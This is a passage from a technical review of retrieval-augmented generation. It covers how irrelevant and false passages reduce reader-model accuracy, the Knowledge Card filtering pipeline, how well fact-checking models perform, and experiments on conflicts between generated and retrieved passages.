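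The benefit of random text came largely from the test's settings. The original prompt required very short answers and included a code for "no answer", and the test cut the output off after 15 tokens. Under these settings, Llama 3 scored 14.6 per cent with the right passage alone and 68.7 per cent with 12 random passages added. Most of its output in the first case was placeholder text copied from the instructions. When Mazuryk and colleagues rewrote the prompt and allowed longer answers, adding 14 random passages lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.6 points in all five models.

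Instead of classing passages as related or random, Amiraz and colleagues scored each one by its distracting effect, the probability that a model answers from it when it should decline. They then tested whether this score predicts harm when the right passage is also present. Passages scoring below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points across seven models, and those above 0.8 lowered it by about 6 to 11. The accuracy of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, fell from 81.1 to 75.2 per cent, so size offered only partial protection. Passages that distracted one model also tended to distract the others.

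Some of the worst distractors contained no false claim about the answer. Amiraz and colleagues had a model write passages that mentioned a wrong answer but denied it or cast doubt on it. One passage called it a misconception that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A small reader model gave that film as its answer, although the accompanying passage named the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A fact-checker that judged the claim correctly would have no reason to remove the distractor.

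### How few distractors it takes

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) found in *The First Drop of Ink* that filtering out half of the related distractors usually prevents far less than half of the harm. They kept the length of the supporting text fixed and varied *p*, the share of distractors that were related to the question, with the rest random or meaningless filler. Accuracy fell steeply as *p* rose from zero to 10 per cent and only slowly afterwards. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B with 128,000 tokens of text, 58 per cent of the total loss in accuracy had occurred by the time *p* reached 10 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the decline had been steady.

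Their explanation is that a model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the text it reads. The share that goes to the right passage is roughly:

attention(*p*) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

Here *a* is the distractors' pull if all were unrelated, *b* is their pull if all were related, and *c* is the pull of everything else in the prompt. Pull grows exponentially with the score the model gives a passage, so a moderate difference in scores makes *b* many times larger than *a*.

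Suppose *b* is 55 times *a* and both are large. Raising the share of related distractors from zero to 10 per cent then cuts attention to the right passage by 84 per cent. A filter that reduces the share from 100 to 50 per cent raises attention only from about 2 to 4 per cent of its level with no related distractors. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the text, and that removing related distractors helped a lot only when almost none remained. This account simplifies one part of the model, but it fits the measured curves.

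Wholly unrelated text also does some harm, but through a different mechanism. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how five open models of at most 8 billion parameters completed sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" before the sentence lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1 units on a logarithmic scale, while falsely stating that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it served as an example of the task. Related text that lacks the answer is therefore not always harmful.

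Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss in accuracy to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Stopping about ten heads, or 1 per cent, from reading the added text recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. Most of the benefit of useful text remained, because largely different heads process that text.

### Tests on reasoning models

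In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave several models that reason before answering either a random document or a near miss, a distractor that a model had written to fit the question. They first removed any distractor that helped with the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of questions that each require several facts.

| Model and question set | No distractor | Random document | Near miss |
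|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Musique | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

Near misses usually did more harm than random documents, and much more for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 on MultihopRAG was a clear exception, losing 29 points with random documents and 7 with near misses. When distractors were present, accuracy fell as the reasoning traces grew longer. Giving the models tools such as a retriever improved their results on clean questions but worsened them on noisy ones.

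*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) measured how often irrelevant text turned a correct answer about a public company into a wrong one. In one group of results, GPT-5 was right about 58 per cent of the time without added text, and irrelevant text made about half of those correct answers wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 15 to 66 per cent across groups. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures are better evidence that capable models still had this weakness than of how large it is now.

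### A true statement out of place or a false one on the point

None of these experiments compares irrelevance and falsehood fairly, because the irrelevant and false passages differ in wording and in the wrong answer they suggest. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) matched the wording and the wrong answer in *MisleadQA*. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions comes with a true statement about a different place, time or entity and a false statement about the right one, both supporting the same wrong answer. For Port Ellery, the true statement might be that another town's lighthouse got its electric lamp in 1924, and the false one that Port Ellery's lighthouse got its lamp that year.

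Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and no separate reasoning step. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly without help, and recorded how often it switched to the suggested wrong answer.

| Misleading statement | Alone (%) | After a correct one (%) | Before a correct one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
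| False, about the right thing | 75.4 | 3.9 | 38.1 |

The false statement did much more harm than the irrelevant one, and adding correct text corrected it less reliably. A true statement about another lighthouse is compatible with the right date for Port Ellery, so a reader given both can use the one that fits. The false statement contradicts the right date, so the reader has to choose between them, and their order then matters a great deal. However, the supporting text came after the question in these prompts, so the first statement was also the closest to the question.

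This result is consistent with CONNER's because every false statement in *MisleadQA* concerns the detail that decides the answer, whereas many errors in ChatGPT's passages did not. The total harm also depends on how common each fault is. Suppose 3 per cent of the passages in a collection contain a decisive falsehood and 20 per cent are true but irrelevant. At the rates for a statement alone, the falsehoods would mislead the reader on about 2 per cent of questions and the irrelevant passages on about 6 per cent. Irrelevance would cause more errors, although each falsehood is more harmful. If a generator wrote decisive falsehoods in 10 per cent of its passages and seldom strayed from the question, falsehood would cause more errors.

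The average for misplaced truths also hides large differences between models and between types of statement. OLMo 2 switched its answer on 72.8 per cent of them, while the other five models averaged 20.6 per cent. Across all six models, statements about a different location in one source misled the reader on 7.6 per cent of questions, while statements about another entity with the same name did so on 73.6 per cent. A relevance score is likely to help less when the statement matches the question more closely.

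Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether each misplaced statement applied to the question. The models correctly rejected 62.4 per cent, so a filter that relied on their judgement would miss more than a third. Even when a model had rejected a statement, it chose the wrong answer that statement suggested 20.3 per cent of the time if it had nothing else to read. Telling the models to use only applicable text reduced errors mainly by making the models abstain.

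A relevance filter works better when the unwanted text is less related to the question. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a model judged passages before the reader model used them. When the unwanted passages belonged to other questions, filtering raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three quarters. Generated passages that gave a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate from the evidence, though the filter still improved the answers.

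## Knowledge Card: filters for relevance, length and truth

A false statement that directly answers the question can get past checks based on the reader model's confidence or a relevance score. Another option is to compare generated text with outside evidence before giving it to the reader model. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this in *Knowledge Card*. Small specialist models write passages, and three filters select the relevant ones, shorten them and score their truth. The system answered many questions about events after the reader model's training. However, its truth filter always lets at least one passage through, and fact-checkers tested in 2026 still accept many false claims.

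### From 75 drafts to three passages

The generators, which Feng and colleagues call knowledge cards, are 25 copies of OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained further on one body of text, such as Wikipedia, biomedical papers, legal contracts, news or Reddit posts. The reader is Codex, which has 175 billion parameters. The cards supply ordinary text, so the system doesn't need access to the reader's weights, and other people can add their own cards. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add a card trained on propaganda under a harmless label.

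In one version of the system, every question goes through the same steps:

1. Each card writes three passages, which makes 75.
2. The relevance filter turns the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It keeps the five passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.
3. The length filter, a summarisation model called Pegasus, shortens each of the five.
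4. The truth filter scores the five and selects three.
5. The reader receives the three summaries, followed by the question.

This order saves work because the system looks up evidence for only five passages. However, the system makes its largest cut, from 75 passages to five, without checking whether the passages are true. In the Port Ellery example, the false 1924 passage could displace a true one that mentions the 1931 lamp in a longer history of the harbour.

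### How the truth filter scores a passage

The truth filter combines two scores, each between 0 and 1. Call the original passage *d*, its summary *d′*, and the documents that a Wikipedia search returns *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. The score is:

*s* = ½ × [faithfulness(*d′*, *d*) + max over *i* of support(*d*, *t*_i)]

The faithfulness score comes from FactKB, a model that checks whether a summary agrees with its source. The support score comes from a fact-checking model that compares the original passage with each retrieved document and keeps the best result. The reader gets only the summary, so the system needs both scores to link the summary to the passage and the passage to the evidence.

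Averaging the two scores lets a high one offset a low one. If the summary of the 1924 passage is perfectly faithful but no document supports the passage, the passage scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The true 1931 passage would also score 0.5 if Wikipedia had nothing on the lighthouse. Taking the maximum causes a similar problem, since one supporting document is enough for a high score even if the others contradict the passage.

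### Why the best of a bad set still passes

Instead of simply taking the passages with the highest scores, the system draws them at random from the *k* highest-scoring ones. The chance of drawing passage *i* is:

p(*i*) = exp(*s*_i) / Σ exp(*s*_j), where the sum covers the top *k* passages

A passage outside the top *k* has no chance. Suppose *k* is three, and compare a set with two good passages to a set in which every passage is poor:

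| Rank | Score in the better set | Chance of being drawn | Score in the poor set | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The cut-off depends on rank, with no minimum score, so in the poor set the system lets through a passage that its own checker rates at 0.3 or less. Even in the better set, the weakest passage has a good chance of being included, about one in two if the system draws two different passages.

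The formula also makes little distinction between high and low scores. Because all scores lie between 0 and 1, the best passage is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the worst one in the top *k*. In the published settings, the filter selects three passages from five. *k* must be larger than the number selected, so it can only be four or five, and the filter rules out at most one passage for certain.

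Feng and colleagues chose a random draw because a fact-checker may find no support for a recent fact. Always taking the highest scores would favour older facts that existing documents confirm. They also warn that the scores favour subjects with many Wikipedia pages. The draw gives new facts a chance of being selected, but falsehoods with the same score have the same chance. A minimum score would exclude the poor set in the table, along with true passages that the checker could not confirm.

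### Asking whether the reader needs more text

Another version of the system adds text only if the reader model answers yes to the question "Do you need more information? (Yes or No)". The prompt includes example questions that the model can answer without help, marked "No", and others that it can't, marked "Yes". After a yes, the system chooses one card, which writes several passages, and adds the passage with the best truth score. To choose the card, the system either has the reader pick one from a list or has it describe the information it needs and finds the card with the closest description.

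Feng and colleagues compared the versions of Knowledge Card on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Codex scored 68.3 per cent with no added text and 70.7 per cent when filtered text was added to every question. Asking Codex first whether it needed more information raised the score to 72.0 per cent when the system matched a card to its request, and to 72.8 per cent when Codex picked a card from the list.

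Filtering text for every question helped mainly in the humanities, where the score rose from 74.2 to 77.2. It made almost no difference in science and mathematics (57.8 to 57.9) or in the social sciences (76.9 to 76.7). Feng and colleagues suggest that first asking the model whether it needs outside knowledge did better because many mathematical questions don't require any. Their comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the version that asks first also uses one chosen card instead of mixing passages from all of them.

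The filters and specialist models also added little on MMLU compared with recitation, a simpler method in which a model writes out relevant passages from memory before it answers. Codex scored 71.9 with recitation, less than a point below the best version of Knowledge Card.

Codex's yes or no on whether it needed help was usually a sensible guide, but it also answered no on a noticeable number of questions that it then got wrong. Its answer depended partly on how it was asked, and was the same across three phrasings in 79.9 per cent of cases. The examples in the prompt may matter a great deal, since the smaller model tested in *Decide Then Retrieve* hardly ever requested retrieval.

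### Questions about the 2022 midterm elections

Feng and colleagues tested whether a specialist model could supply facts newer than the reader's training data. They trained one card on news about the 2022 US midterm elections and collected the results of 510 races. The reader, Codex, had training data that ended before the elections. In the open version of the test, Codex had to name the winner of each race. In the two-choice version, it chose between the two leading candidates, and the four-choice version added two other politicians from the same state.

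| Text given to Codex | Open (EM) | Two choices (%) | Four choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 90.9 | 60.8 |
| Generated knowledge prompting | 45.0 | 89.1 | 53.5 |
| Recitation | 44.4 | 89.3 | 52.3 |
| GenRead | 55.6 | 77.4 | 59.0 |
| Knowledge Card, filters on every question | 83.6 | 81.6 | 64.5 |
| Knowledge Card, asks first, card matched to request | 87.5 | 89.5 | 63.0 |
| Knowledge Card, asks first, card picked from list | 75.3 | 91.9 | 67.6 |

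Generated knowledge prompting and recitation lowered the open score by about 10 points. Both gave Codex text based only on its pre-election training data, which may have reinforced outdated answers.

Codex could score 55.1 without any news because most incumbents won again. In the 88 races where the incumbent was not re-elected, it named the right winner only once. Knowledge Card named the right winner in 63 of them with filters on every question, and in 77 when it asked first and matched the card to the reader's request. Over all 510 races, the rise from 55.1 to 83.6 is about 145 more correct answers. Only 62 of those came from the 88 races, so the card also helped with races that incumbents won.

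In the two-choice version, filtering text for every question lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 81.6 per cent. A lack of facts can't fully explain the fall, because the same system did slightly better when it had to produce the winner's name itself. One possible cause is that the question named both candidates, so the cards generated text about the loser as well. The first filter would keep such text because it would appear highly relevant.

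A system that gave Codex the same election news through a retriever scored 52.1 on the open questions, lower than Codex alone, so the card's advantage over retrieval may be due in large part to a poor retriever. The results are also weak evidence on whether the random draw helps new facts pass the filter, because Wikipedia had probably listed the winners by the time of the experiment and the fact-checker could have confirmed them.

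### The ablation used a different task

Feng and colleagues removed the filters one at a time to find out how much each contributed. Accuracy fell in every case, and it fell most without the truth filter. This fits CONNER's finding that factuality predicted valid answers better than relevance did for generated passages. However, the test used misinformation detection instead of question answering. The reader had to judge whether a news article was trustworthy or, in a harder version, label it as trusted, hoax, propaganda or satire.

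False supporting text may be more harmful in that task, because a false passage can seem to confirm a false article, so we can't assume that the truth filter would also contribute most on the midterm questions or MMLU.

On the same task, some of the extra text added little. In the version with two labels, Codex had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) of 65.6 per cent on its own, 89.8 with all the cards and 90.0 with only the Wikipedia card. The full set did help in the version with four labels, where Codex scored 70.6 with all the cards and 65.3 with only the Wikipedia card. Generating more drafts from each card made little difference because the drafts were largely alike. Keeping more passages after the relevance filter lowered accuracy.

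The filters also did not guarantee that an extra card would help. When Feng and colleagues added five cards one by one to GPT-3.5 Turbo, balanced accuracy rose from 80.1 per cent with no cards to 85.7 with four, then fell to 76.5 when they added the fifth, the Wikipedia card. But macro F1 rose from 73.1 to 75.3 in that last step. Macro F1 is the average across labels of a score that combines how many cases of a label the model finds and how often it is right when it uses that label.

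### How well fact-checkers work when they have the evidence

The checking models in Knowledge Card date from 2021 and 2023, so later tests give a better idea of what a truth filter can do now. In the easiest setup, the checker receives a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports the claim.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 checkers on claims from 14 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, did best, with a macro F1 of 88.7. MiniCheck, a specialised 7-billion-parameter model, scored 81.2 and would be much cheaper to run on large numbers of claims. It fell furthest behind on claims that required several steps of reasoning.

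Some of the apparent errors were faults in the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues found that about 16 per cent of their 1,749 test items were ambiguous or had the wrong label. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models after they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

More recent checkers still make frequent mistakes on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reported a balanced accuracy of 79.5 per cent for GauntletScore, which combines three models. Their company sells the system, but the best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026 scored almost the same. GauntletScore accepted 81.9 per cent of supported claims and rejected 77.2 per cent of unsupported ones. For one of its component models used alone, the figures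 were 89.1 and 66.6 per cent.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. At GauntletScore's average rates, the filter would remove about 77 false claims and 163 true ones. The share of false claims would fall from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, but about two thirds of the rejected claims would be true. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily the system can replace the true claims it loses.

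A single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary is especially hard to catch. On one set of news summaries, GauntletScore detected 33 of 57 unsupported claims, and the component model detected 21. Knowledge Card's faithfulness score must detect the same kind of error, although its source passages are much shorter than news articles.

### How well they work when they must find it

A filter for generated passages usually has to search for evidence as well as judge it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much harder the search makes the task. They took 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Six models then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle.

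Without evidence, the models' macro F1 ranged from 44 to 60. It rose to between 69 and 77 when they received the passage needed to decide the answer, and ranged from 46 to 71 when they had to find that passage among up to ten web pages. Giving the models several full pages instead of one lowered scores only a little for the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, but more for most of the smaller open models.

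All six models were 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. The difference was statistically significant for three of them. A truth filter may therefore be least reliable on the claims where errors do the most harm.

Showing a checker the whole answer can also bias its judgement. When one open model saw only the claim and the passage needed to check it, it labelled 54 per cent of claims as supported. When it also saw the question and the full answer, the figure rose to 93 per cent. The figures for the commercial models changed much less, but a filter built on a small model should probably check each claim without seeing the full answer.

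Niwa and colleagues had three professional annotators compare each claim with about nine pages from approved sites. The annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29 per cent of the claims. A filter that keeps only confirmed text would discard all of these, including any that were true.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias towards rejection in VeriScore, an automatic checker that searches the web for each claim. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. The paper also found that, for biographies, the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search supported. Knowledge Card relied on Wikipedia, so its checker probably gave low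 scores to many true passages.

Other checkers accept too many unsupported claims. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several checkers on long answers that people had annotated claim by claim. The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each checker accepted as true. SAFE and VeriFastScore are earlier systems that search the web. EAVer is an 8-billion-parameter model they trained to group related claims and search only when its confidence is low. The search counts in the table are averages over this test and another one.

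| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted (%) | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42.1 | 0 |
| SAFE | 65.6 | 106.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3 | 15.6 |
| EAVer | 35.9 | 3.1 |

SAFE searched the most and let through the most falsehoods, so more searching does not guarantee a better filter. Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

### What checking costs

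Checking text can cost far more than generating it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write misleading news articles and then had an AI agent with web search check them. Checking an article cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing it. The misleading articles often cited real institutions for claims that were hard to check, so ordinary background passages should take less work to filter. But a system that generates many drafts and fact-checks all of them could still spend most of its budget on the checks.

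More elaborate checking isn't always worth the price. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested ways to detect faulty references in bibliographies. A single model call cost cents per reference, and agents that used tools cost two to five times as much without a proportional gain in accuracy. Human checking is much more expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about 7.50 dollars per claim, or roughly 85 dollars for an average answer of 11 claims.

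GauntletScore saves money by having two cheap models read every claim and using a more expensive one only when either is not confident that the evidence supports the claim. The cheap models settled 20 per cent of the claims by themselves, and 98.7 per cent of those verdicts were correct.

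## Tests of conflict: a wrong generated passage against a correct retrieved one

Truth filters let many false claims through, so a reader will sometimes get a false generated passage alongside a correct retrieved one. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* tested which one a reader follows. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models usually followed the generated passage, whether it was right or wrong. Later experiments suggest that how a passage is written matters more than whether a model wrote it.

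### How the test works

The researchers started with 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA. For each question, the retriever Contriever supplied its top Wikipedia passage, about 100 words long, and a language model wrote a background passage. Generated passages often exceed 250 words, and length could affect the reader's choice between the two passages, so the prompt set a target length. This brought the average lengths to within 3 per cent of each other.

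In the main test, the same model wrote the passage and read it. It first answered each question twice, once from each passage alone. The researchers kept a question only if it met two conditions:

- Each answer appeared word for word in its passage, so it had probably come from there.
- Exactly one of the two answers was correct.

The reader then received both passages in random order, and its new answer showed which one it had followed. In the Port Ellery example, an answer of 1931 would indicate the retrieved passage and 1924 the generated one.

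Let ρ_gen be the share of answers that match the generated passage's answer, and ρ_ret the share that match the retrieved passage's answer. The measure of preference is:

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

It runs from −1, when the reader always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, when it always follows the generated one. If only the retrieved passages are right, a perfect reader scores −1. On one such set, GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer 67.83 per cent of the time and the retrieved passage's answer 12.91 per cent of the time:

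DiffGR = (67.83 − 12.91) / (67.83 + 12.91) = 0.68

The other 19 per cent of answers matched neither passage's answer, and DiffGR ignores them.

### GPT-4 did little better than trusting every generated passage

The table gives exact match scores on the Natural Questions conflicts. The paper reports the two middle columns, and the last two are calculated from those scores and the number of questions in each group.

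| Model | Generated passage right | Retrieved passage right | All conflicts | Always trusting the generated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34 | 17.69 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85 | 14.94 | 61.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.22 | 18.64 | 55.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.77 | 21.51 | 46.5 | 50.7 |

For GPT-4, the generated passage was right on 1,120 questions and the retrieved one on 763. GPT-4 correctly answered about 1,023 of the first group and 135 of the second, which is 1,158 out of 1,883, or 61.5 per cent. Always copying the generated passage would have got 1,120 right, or 59.5 per cent, so GPT-4 got only about 38 more questions right by having both passages to compare. Llama 2 7B would have done better by always copying the generated passage.

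GPT-4 had some reason to prefer its own passages, which were right more often than the retrieved ones in these conflicts. But it could hardly tell when the retrieved passage was the right one. It also preferred generated passages when Llama 2 7B wrote them, although they were right in only 600 conflicts and the retrieved passages in 1,627. On a subset of 545 questions where the retrieved passage was right, GPT-4 gave the generated passage's answer 62.2 per cent of the time and the correct answer 26.4 per cent.

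With better retrieval, Llama 2 7B's DiffGR fell only slightly, from 0.50 with Contriever to 0.47 with passages that people had marked as containing the answer.

These results cover selected hard cases. GPT-4's conflicts made up 15 per cent of the Natural Questions pool, and the filtering removed any question for which both passages led to the right answer. The test also used one passage of each kind, while a real system may supply several. The models date from 2023.

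### Why readers followed the generated passage

A generated passage comes from the model's own knowledge, so the model might have preferred it because it matched the answer the model would have given anyway. To test this, the researchers asked each model the questions without any passage and kept only those where its answer differed from both passages' answers. For GPT-3.5, this left 457 questions from Natural Questions on which the retrieved passage was right. Its DiffGR on them was the 0.68 calculated above, compared with 0.66 before the filtering, and it gave its unaided answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Agreement with the model's unaided answer is therefore not the main cause of the preference. But a model could answer 1928 unaided and still assign 1924 a fairly high probability, and the filter would not exclude such cases.

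Similarity to the question explains more of the preference for generated text. In the TriviaQA conflicts where the generated passage was wrong, its word overlap with the question averaged 0.37, compared with 0.18 for the correct retrieved passage. The researchers sorted the questions into five equal groups by the gap in similarity between the two passages, and the preference for generated text generally grew with the gap.

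One TriviaQA question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the defence line that Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. GPT-3.5's passage gave the wrong answer, "Westwall", in its first sentence, which repeated the question almost word for word. It then dated the line's construction to between 1936 and 1940, well after that war. The Wikipedia passage contained the right answer, the Hindenburg Line, but it described two Siegfried Lines and said that the British name spread to the other Allies, so a reader has to put those facts together to find the answer.

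This evidence is only correlational. The researchers tried to vary similarity directly, but models had difficulty writing passages that answered a question without resembling it. Still, a relevance filter that ranks passages by similarity to the question could share the reader's bias.

Completeness also matters, since retrieved passages are often unfinished pieces of articles, while generated ones are complete. The researchers had the generators write longer passages, cut these to the length of the retrieved ones, and compared them with passages written to that length. They used only questions to which the versions were about equally similar.

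| Reader and question set | DiffGR, written to length | DiffGR, cut to length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Cutting at the end of a sentence gave nearly the same results as cutting in the middle of one, so the preference was for complete passages, not just complete sentences. But completeness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 still followed the cut passages almost three times as often as the retrieved ones (a DiffGR of 0.48).

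### Does it matter that a model wrote the passage?

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) got what looks like the opposite result. They took passages written by people, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase them, and inserted either the right answer or a false one. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed a correct human passage over its own false paraphrase 70.3 per cent of the time, and Llama 2 did so 81.4 per cent.

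The difference probably comes from how the passages were made. A paraphrase of a retrieved passage keeps much the same content and structure, so it lacks the advantages in similarity and completeness of a passage written for the question. When Chen and colleagues had models write passages from a question and its correct answer, GPT-3.5 chose these over human passages in 86 per cent of cases on Natural Questions, but Llama 2 did so in only 38 per cent.

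Those last two figures come from 100 passages and from asking the models which passage they had used, which models often get wrong. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, removed documents one at a time to find the one that most affected an answer. Llama 3.1 70B named that document for only 26 per cent of questions.

No published study seems to have repeated the original conflict test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026). It kept the same retrieved Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 questions and gave four readers either the original pages or one of 13 altered versions. Models wrote eight of the versions, including summaries, paraphrases and lists of facts, and simpler tools made the other five by shortening the pages.

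The readers showed no general preference for the model-written versions. Their accuracy depended mainly on whether the rewritten text still contained the answer. This supports the view that authorship alone matters little. But Ross and colleagues did not test a false generated passage against a true retrieved one, so their results don't show that newer readers would handle such a conflict better.

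### When readers resist what they read

The reading model's own answer has a clearer effect when one of the passages supports it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had eight models answer questions unaided and write out the background to their answers. ChatGPT then wrote a passage arguing for a different answer to each question. The researchers dropped any question for which a passage did not support its answer, or for which a model changed its answer after reading its own background.

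They measured how often a model kept its original answer:

memorization ratio = *f*_m / (*f*_m + *f*_c)

Here *f*_m is how often the model gives its original answer, and *f*_c is how often it gives the opposing one. The table shows this ratio as a percentage on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
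| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 |

Both models almost always changed their answers when all the evidence contradicted them. They did so much less often when one passage supported their original answer, and GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time even when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. It kept its answer most often on well-known subjects. This tendency preserves wrong answers as well as correct ones, and GPT-4's unaided answers on PopQA were right only 50.8 per cent of the time before the filtering.

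This suggests a danger in adding generated text to retrieved text. A model's own supporting passage will often repeat the answer the model would have given without it. If that answer is wrong, the passage can add just enough support for the reader to reject correct evidence that it would otherwise have accepted.

Models were also more likely to accept an opposing passage if it was coherent. Earlier experiments created conflicts by swapping names, which produced sentences such as one saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. Xie and colleagues found that models often resisted such passages but readily accepted ones written from scratch. Chen and colleagues made their false passages by inserting a wrong answer into existing text, which may partly explain why their readers did so well.

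### How prior belief and new evidence combine

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, put the effect of prior belief into a formula and tested it on twelve models in more than ten million trials. For a suggested answer compared with one alternative, it amounts to:

odds after = (odds before)^*w* × *e*^*φ*

The odds are the probability of the suggested answer divided by that of the alternative. The term *e*^*φ* is the effect of the evidence, and *w* is the weight the model gives its earlier view. A reader following the rules of probability would have a *w* of 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their earlier views too little weight.

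Suppose a reader initially assigns 1931 four times the probability of 1924, and a passage multiplies the odds of 1924 by three. With a *w* of 1, the odds of 1924 become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the reader keeps 1931. With a *w* of 0.4, they become 0.25^0.4 × 3 ≈ 1.7, and the reader switches to 1924. If the reader had initially assigned 1931 a hundred times the probability of 1924, the odds with the same *w* would be 0.01^0.4 × 3 ≈ 0.48, and it would keep 1931.

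A false answer is therefore more persuasive if the reader already finds it plausible. Kawada and Kellis found that models accepted their own typical errors more readily than errors typical of other sources. This may be why most readers in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* preferred their own passages to those of other models, and why the preference remained when questions on which a passage matched the reader's first answer were removed. A generator with the same weights as the reader is likely to write errors that the reader finds plausible.

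Checking a suggestion did not always stop a model from adopting it. On logic problems, models adopted answers that they had correctly rejected in a separate check 93 to 100 per cent of the time. The trials used short suggested answers to reasoning problems, so the rates may differ for factual questions with full passages. Even so, a system that asks the reader to check a passage should remove any passage that fails, because the reader may still use it.

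### Six types of conflict

Passages can disagree without any of them being false. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, built a set of 5,781 examples that covers six types of conflict:

| Type | How the passages differ | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some are false | Choose the answer with true support |
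| Inferential | They conflict only after some reasoning | Work out what follows, if anything does |
| Temporal | Each is true for a different time | Choose the one that fits the date in the question |
| Granularity | They give compatible answers in more or less detail | Combine them |
| Perspective | They take opposing positions | Present each position |
| Ambiguity | They describe different things with the same name | Cover each of them |

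The false date for the Port Ellery lamp creates a misinformation conflict. If there were two places called Port Ellery and the other got its lamp in 1924, the same two dates would create an ambiguity conflict, and both passages would be true. A filter that treats every disagreement as an error would then discard good evidence.

For the first three types, Yang and colleagues scored how often seven models gave the right answer. These are four of the results, in per cent:

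| Model | Misinformation | Inferential | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 61.9 |
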